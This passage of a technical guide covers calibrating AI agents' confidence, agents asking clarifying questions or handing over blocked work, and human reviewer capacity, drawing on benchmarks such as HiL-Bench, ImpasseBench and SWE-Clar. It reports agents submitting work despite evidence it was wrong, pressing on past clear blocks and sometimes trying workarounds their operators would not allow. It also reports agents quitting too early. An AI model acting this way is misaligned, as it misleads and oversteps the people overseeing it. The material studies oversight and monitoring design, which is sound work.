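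In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) work out when using a second predictor is guaranteed to improve the main model. They assume that the second predictor, which may be weaker, is calibrated. If the two sets of predictions contradict each other, meaning they can't both be calibrated, the main model must be wrong somewhere, and a correction can remove the contradiction. No correction is guaranteed to help if both could be calibrated at once.

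In the paper's example, the main model predicts 10% for half the cases and 70% for the other half, which averages 40%. The reference gives 50% for every case. If the reference is right, the main model's predictions are too low on average. Under the Brier score, the smallest correction to that average adds 10 points to each prediction, giving 20% and 80%. This lowers the Brier score by 0.01 whatever the true rate in each half, as long as the two rates average 50%.

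The agent's confidence averages 80% across the 200 runs, so a reference that always gives the true base rate of 45% would lower every confidence by 35 points, to 55%, 35% or 15%. ECE would fall from 0.35 to 0.06 and the Brier score from 0.370 to 0.2475. That is a big improvement, but stating 45% for every run would give the same Brier score. The method also requires knowing the base rate, which someone must have learned from outcomes. If the team had wrongly believed that 70% of runs succeed, the same method would have given 80%, 60% and 40%, with an ECE of 0.25.

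Kong and colleagues cut ECE by over 40% on common multiple-choice benchmarks, using the base versions of three 8-billion-parameter models as references. They point out that a small labelled set can help test whether the reference is better calibrated. A team that can get these labels should do so before choosing among these methods, since a few dozen may also be enough for a first Platt fit.

### From a heuristic to a calibrated signal

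A team can begin with an untested score and replace its assumptions one at a time:

1. From the first day, log the raw score, the prompt and model version, and enough of each run for someone to judge it later. Review every action that would be serious if it went wrong.
2. Spend most of the remaining review budget on the worst-looking scores and about a quarter on random runs. Record the chance that each run had of being picked.
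3. After about 20 random labels, look for gross errors, such as a 50% failure rate where the scores imply 13%.
4. After 100 or more labels, measure AUROC and its interval. If the interval includes 0.5, the ranking is still unproven, and the team should look for a better score while it collects more labels.
5. Once the score ranks runs usefully, fit a recalibration map and test it on runs left out of the fit.
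6. Choose a threshold from costs or from an error target, fix it, and test it on further labelled runs before the agent acts alone.

The agent toolkit Bernstein automates a simple version of this. According to its *Empirical confidence from outcome history*, the toolkit records the outcome of each decision and returns the average for that type of agent and decision. If it has fewer than a minimum number of samples, it returns no value, which is a good default because users can't mistake a missing value for a measurement. The average is only a base rate, however, so it can't separate an easy case from a hard one of the same type. Many of the AUROCs in this field are well above 0.5, so the documentation goes too far when it justifies ignoring stated confidence by calling it uncorrelated with correctness.

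*Spec*, a practitioner's playbook for financial firms, recommends that teams that grade confidence as low, medium or high check a sample of outputs from each grade every month or quarter. It recommends counting how often reviewers approve or correct the outputs and how often high-confidence outputs are wrong, then adjusting the thresholds.

### Wording that matches the evidence

People tend to drop a number's caveats when they copy it from a log to a dashboard to a report, so the wording that describes the number should include them.

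| What the team has | Wording it can support | Wording that claims too much |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no labels | "The agent stated 90% confidence." | "This run has a 90% chance of success." |
| A ranking, no labels | "This run is in the lowest tenth by confidence." | "This is one of our riskiest runs." |
| 20 random audits | "10 of 20 randomly chosen runs failed." | "The agent's failure rate is 50%." |
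| A ranking tested on 200 labelled runs | "Failures were more common at lower confidence." | "Runs above 80% are safe." |
| A map tested on fresh runs | "About half of similar runs with this score succeeded." | "This score will mean 50% after the next update." |

If a field in the software is called "success probability", a developer may later multiply it by a loss as if it were a calibrated probability. "Stated confidence" or "risk grade, unvalidated" is harder to misuse, and the team can rename the field once the calibration map has passed its test.

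## Whether agents ask at the right time, and whether reviewers catch the errors

Deferring reduces errors only if the agent hands over the right work and the person who receives it does it better than the agent would. An agent working from an incomplete request has to notice that something is missing, ask or stop, and then use the answer correctly. It can fail at any one of these steps even if it is good at the other two, so a team can't tell what to fix from a test that reports only the final success rate.

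### Noticing that information is missing

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, released April 2026) tests whether agents ask about gaps in a request. It takes 300 tasks that leading models can usually solve and removes, blurs or contradicts three to five details in each. Half the tasks are software changes and half are SQL database queries. One question asks about "quick pit stops" without defining quick. Many gaps become visible only when the agent explores the code or the database. On the SQL tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore and 11% when it had only the task description.

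The agent can put questions to a simulated colleague, played by the language model Llama 3.3 70B. If a question targets one of the gaps, the colleague supplies the missing detail. Otherwise it replies that the question is irrelevant. The score, Ask-F1, combines precision $P$, the share of questions that are relevant, with recall $R$, the share of gaps that the agent resolves:

$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

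An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, of which 8% are relevant, scores only 14.5%.

The table shows how often each model solved a task in at least one of three attempts, both when it was given every detail and when it had to decide what to ask.

| Tasks and model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
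| SQL, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| SQL, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| SQL, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |

These losses are much larger than the rate at which the agents missed individual gaps, because a task counts as solved only if the agent resolves every gap in it. If a task has four gaps, an agent that finds each one independently 61% of the time finds all four only 14% of the time. An agent that finds each one 90% of the time would still miss at least one in about a third of such tasks.

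The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 asked fewer than two questions per SQL task, although the average task had four gaps. It usually built on a wrong assumption without noticing it. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per task, many of them too vague to get an answer. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed a problem and submitted its work anyway. A model judge attributed 20 of Claude's SQL failures to pursuing the wrong goal or making something up. In 8 of these, Claude submitted a result despite explicit evidence that the result was wrong, even though it could have asked. Twenty cases are too few to reliably estimate how often this happens.

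#### Newer models and better instructions

Models have improved a lot since April. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3, compared with 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9.7 for GPT-5.4. The April paper gave Opus 4.6 a combined success rate of 24%, so its scores aren't comparable with the leaderboard's. The leaderboard doesn't include scores with full information, so we can't tell how much of the remaining shortfall comes from failing to ask.

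The software around the model also matters. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran the tasks in commercial coding tools. With the tools' default settings, Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 7% and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%. Adding a simpler tool for asking questions, with firm instructions to use it, raised Codex to 53% but Claude Code only to 15%. When told that it must ask, Codex increased its average number of questions per attempt from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code gained more from a rule against filling gaps by inferring from the existing code. A team therefore has to test its instructions on its own combination of model and tool.

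#### Training an agent to ask

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B to ask better questions. Each relevant question added 0.3 points to the agent's reward, and each irrelevant or repeated one subtracted 0.1. At the end of the run, the agent also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. According to the results chart in *HiL Bench*, training on SQL raised Ask-F1 from 18% to 46% and the share of tasks solved from 11% to 24%. Training on software tasks raised Ask-F1 from 4% to 21% and the share solved from 1% to 7%. Each test used 30 new tasks, so the SQL-trained agent solved only about four more SQL tasks than before. Training on one type of task also improved questions on the other, though by less.

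Under this reward, a question is worth asking whenever it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, even without counting the bonus at the end. A team whose staff should rarely be interrupted would want a larger penalty for irrelevant questions. It would also need to include tasks with no missing information in the training. Every HiL-Bench task has gaps, so neither the score nor the reward measures whether an agent can recognize a request that needs no questions.

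### Acting on evidence that the work is blocked

Sometimes the request is clear but the agent can't carry it out, for example because it has no permission to edit the file. In *Knowing When to Stop* (October 2026), Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested whether coding agents stop in this situation. Their benchmark, ImpasseBench, adds twelve kinds of fault to 102 solvable repair tasks. They ran eight models on it, for a total of 19,371 runs. Six of the faults need outside help. Others clear if the agent tries again, prevent it only from testing a repair, or involve a bug that is already gone.

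For each fault, a set of rules defines when the agent has seen enough. If an edit fails, for example, the agent may find that the file belongs to the system administrator and that it can't change the permissions. After that, further attempts are pointless. Chen and colleagues ran every task with and without a tool for handing the work to a person. Even without that tool, agents could end the run and report that they hadn't verified the work. These are the results for the six faults that need outside help:

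| | Without the handover tool | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that gathered sufficient evidence | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| Average step at which the evidence was sufficient | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Average number of tool calls after that | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that used up the 80-step limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |

The agents had almost always seen the evidence they needed, but many carried on anyway, and a few tried workarounds that their operators wouldn't have allowed. The presence of evidence in a run's record doesn't prove that the model understood it. However, the tool changed what agents did without changing what they had seen, so failure to understand can't be the main explanation for the models that responded to it. The tool came with instructions to hand over persistent faults, and the experiment doesn't separate the tool's effect from that of the instructions.

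Easier handovers also led agents to give up too soon, but only in ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra. In each, the fault would have cleared after two failed calls.

Some models often ignored the tool, and Qwen3-Coder-30B used it in only 19.7% of the runs that needed outside help. For this model, Chen and colleagues added a monitor outside the agent to detect patterns such as the refused edit and permission change described above. When it found one, it reminded the agent to review what work was still possible and offered a partly completed handover form. On 102 tasks from another benchmark, this raised the share of blocked runs that the agent handed over from 16.3% to 42.5%. A script then removed the fault and let the agent continue, and the share of these tasks solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Results on tasks without faults hardly changed. The monitor was tested with only this one model.

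A handover also has to describe the state of the work. GPT-5.6 Terra judged the reports without knowing which model had written each one, and rated 74% of them sufficient to act on. Nearly all the reports named the obstacle and the help needed, but 36% described the agent's progress incompletely. Whoever takes over may then have to work out which changes the agent made and whether it tested them, so the form should ask for both.

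### Getting the answers and using them

An agent can ask a few good questions and still fail because it stops asking too early or misunderstands the replies. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) measures these failures separately, using 100 tasks built from software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent first inspects the files and can question a simulated client for as long as it chooses, then writes the software without further help. A separate copy of the agent, starting from the same conversation, answers questions about what the client wants, so the benchmark can compare what the agent understood with what it built.

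GPT-6 Astra completed 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. With 100 tasks each, their 95% intervals overlap heavily, so their order could be due to chance. Two cheaper models also did the tasks without asking anything and with the full requirements supplied.

| Model | No questions | Questions first | Full requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
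| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 43 points, and complete information would have raised it by another 26. The model failed the remaining 25% of tasks even with complete information, so better questions wouldn't have helped with those.

Across all nine models tested, agents stopped asking when the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements on average. They could infer some of the rest from the files or from partial answers. On these tasks, stopping too early left far more requirements unclear than misunderstanding complete answers did. Among fully disclosed requirements, the agents explained 3% to 6% incorrectly and another 2% to 15% incompletely. They also failed to build some of what they had understood. For 7.6% of all the requirements, GPT-6 Astra gave a correct explanation but wrote software that failed the tests.

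The timing of the questions mattered too. When the two cheaper models could keep asking while they wrote the software, their success rates fell from 49% to 26% and from 39% to 13%, possibly because new answers contradicted assumptions already built into the code. This result can be reconciled with HiL-Bench, where most gaps appear only during the work, because SWE-Clar's agents could read the files before asking, and HiL-Bench shows how much that exploration reveals. A reasonable default is to let the agent explore and settle its questions before it starts making changes.

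A simulated client or colleague is always available and never gets annoyed. Real people may answer late, misunderstand the question or change their minds, so these results probably overstate how much agents would gain from asking.

### Acting against stated confidence

An agent's decisions can also contradict its stated confidence. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, 2025) obtained confidence estimates from seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and separately gave them choices that should have depended on those estimates.

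In one experiment, models estimated the chances of future events, then saw prediction market odds and placed a bet. No model bet on the side favoured by its own estimate more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often made most of their bets against their own estimates. Nearly all the models could choose the right side of a bet on a fair coin, so they understood the task. But market odds are evidence, so a model might reasonably change its mind after seeing them, even though the prompt told it to bet on its own beliefs.

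The second experiment is harder to explain away. The models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool. The prompt said the tool gave reliably correct answers and told them to use it only if they were unsure. They often didn't use it even when their confidence in their own answer was near zero. For some combinations of model and confidence measure, confidence and tool use were almost unrelated.

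In a third experiment, when the models were told their answer was wrong, they sometimes abandoned high-confidence answers and defended low-confidence ones.

Better-calibrated models weren't clearly more consistent. The average correlation between calibration and consistency was 0.17, but seven models are too few to show that the two are unrelated. All seven are old, so a team should repeat the test with its own models.

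Other evidence suggests that confidence affects what models do, but too weakly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B declined to answer more often as its confidence fell. Without a threshold in the prompt, it became more likely to decline than to answer when its confidence dropped below about 39%. When the prompt set a threshold, raising it by one point had the same effect as lowering the model's confidence by about 1.5 points, so the model gave its confidence too little weight relative to the threshold.

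### Leaving the decision to the agent or to an outside rule

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models weigh their confidence against the value of help and the penalty for asking. A correct answer from the model or an expert earned one point, and asking the expert deducted a stated number of points. At the highest penalty, 1.5 points, a model that asked scored at most −0.5, while a model that answered wrongly on its own scored zero. All seven open models in the main test still asked, in 21% to 94% of cases.

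Lower confidence made every model more likely to ask for help, but the expert's accuracy had little effect on how often they asked. When help was free, raising that accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6. These models were small and had reasoning switched off. GPT-5-mini made better use of stated costs in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment.

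You et al. then used an outside rule, instead of the model's own judgment, to decide whether to use the model's or the expert's answer to trivia questions. The rule compared the model's calibrated confidence with the expert's expected score after deductions. The answers stayed the same. For each of eight models, using the rule raised the score by 0.18 to 0.27 points per question over the model's own decisions.

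A simpler rule that used one accuracy figure for each model, instead of a confidence for each question, did just as well. At any given cost, this rule sends either every question to the expert or none, so most of the gain must have come from knowing when asking was worth the cost. A team that has stable costs and needs to choose which tasks to defer may gain less, and would still need a confidence score that ranks its tasks well.

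Putting the calculation in the prompt instead can make a model's answers less accurate. In the original version of the test, supplying a table of expected scores lowered the accuracy of three of the models' own answers by 6 to 36 points. Ordinary software can also do the calculation easily, and its threshold won't change when the wording of the task changes.

An outside rule can act only on the information it receives. If an agent guesses what "quick" means without noticing that it has guessed, its confidence may stay high enough to pass any threshold. The agent should therefore look for gaps and write the questions, since both require understanding the task. Software should compare probabilities and consequences, require approval for irreversible actions, and step in when the record shows a known kind of obstacle. KnowNo, the robot system described earlier, divides the work similarly: a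 language model proposes possible actions, and a fixed cut-off determines whether to ask.

A team can find out which ability its agent lacks by planting gaps in tasks it normally completes, and running each task with and without the missing details:

| What the team sees | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never mentions the gap | Noticing | More exploration before it starts, or a second model that looks for gaps |
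| It mentions the gap but carries on | Acting | A handover tool, firmer instructions or an outside rule |
| It gets the answer but still fails | Using the answer | A check of the finished work against each answer |
| It fails even with every detail supplied | Doing the task itself | A more capable agent |

The team should include some complete tasks as well, to see how often the agent interrupts people for no reason.

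### Whether reviewers agree on what is risky

Two people reviewing the same deferred action may judge it differently. *Oversight Has a Capacity* examines this with 125 actions by coding agents, such as installing a package or deploying software to a test server. Its author, Turan, chose mostly difficult cases and labelled each action as safe, needing approval or forbidden. Language models then labelled the same actions in the roles of three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one who follows company rules strictly.

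Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. This statistic compares the observed agreement $A_o$ with the agreement $A_e$ that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{A_o-A_e}{1-A_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If two reviewers would agree 40% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.52 means they agree on 71% of the actions. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe.

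The figure is weak evidence of how much real reviewers would disagree. The three simulated reviewers disagreed partly because their prompts assigned them different attitudes to risk. Real colleagues might agree more if they had the same training and written rules, or less if they came from different departments.

Disagreement between reviewers also affects calibration, because a "90% chance that the action is acceptable" depends on whose labels the team used. The team can have two people label the same sample independently, discuss the cases where they differ, and write down a rule for each common type of case. If they still disagree, the sample at least shows how much the labels depend on the reviewer.

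### How extra reviews could let more errors through

The cost rule for deferring included a chance that the reviewer gets the case wrong. If that chance rises with the number of reviews, sending more work to a person can make the whole system less safe. Turan simulated this with a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first $C$ reviews and then gets steadily worse. The chance of catching a dangerous action at review number $\ell$ is

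$$R(\ell)=\max\bigl(0.2,\;1-0.02\max(0,\ell-C)\bigr).$$

With $C=25$, the reviewer catches all dangerous actions up to the 25th review, half of them at the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th onwards.

The simulated system sends an action for review if the action's risk score reaches a threshold, and otherwise lets it run. A dangerous action can get through because the system never sent it for review or because a tired reviewer approved it.

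| Reviews before fatigue starts | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | If every action gets a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The result follows from the assumed curve, including its chosen slope of 0.02 and floor of 20%. The reviewers and their fatigue were simulated, and Turan states that the simulation isn't evidence about people. The model also leaves out breaks and second reviewers. It is useful for showing what a team would need to measure.

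The formula also gives a rough test for adding one more review. While the reviewer is tiring, each extra review lowers the chance of catching every later dangerous action by two points. If $m$ dangerous actions are still to come, the extra review costs $0.02m$ catches on average. It gains $dR$, where $d$ is the chance that the extra action is dangerous and $R$ is the reviewer's current chance of catching it. The review is worthwhile only if

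$$d>\frac{0.02\,m}{R}.$$

With five dangerous actions still to come and a reviewer who catches 80%, an action is worth the reviewer's attention only if it has at least a 12.5% chance of being dangerous. This threshold treats all dangerous actions as equally harmful, so an action that could cause severe harm can deserve review at a lower probability.

The order of the reviews matters just as much. In this model, extra reviews do harm only when routine cases come before dangerous ones and reduce the attention the dangerous ones get. A team that reviews finished work can avoid this by sorting each day's queue with the riskiest cases first, but an agent that waits for approval during a run can't choose when its dangerous actions occur. For live approvals, it helps more to remove routine requests, for example by letting the agent read files without asking, and to share the rest among several people.

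A team can measure the curve instead of assuming it by planting known errors in the review queue and counting how many its reviewers catch. The errors should resemble the agent's real ones, and the system must prevent any approved error from taking effect. Planting 50 errors early in reviewers' shifts and 50 late in them is enough to detect a large decline. If the reviewers catch 45 of the early errors and 35 of the late ones, the catch rate has fallen by 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 35 points. The team can then use the late rate in its cost rule for cases that reach a reviewer late in a shift.
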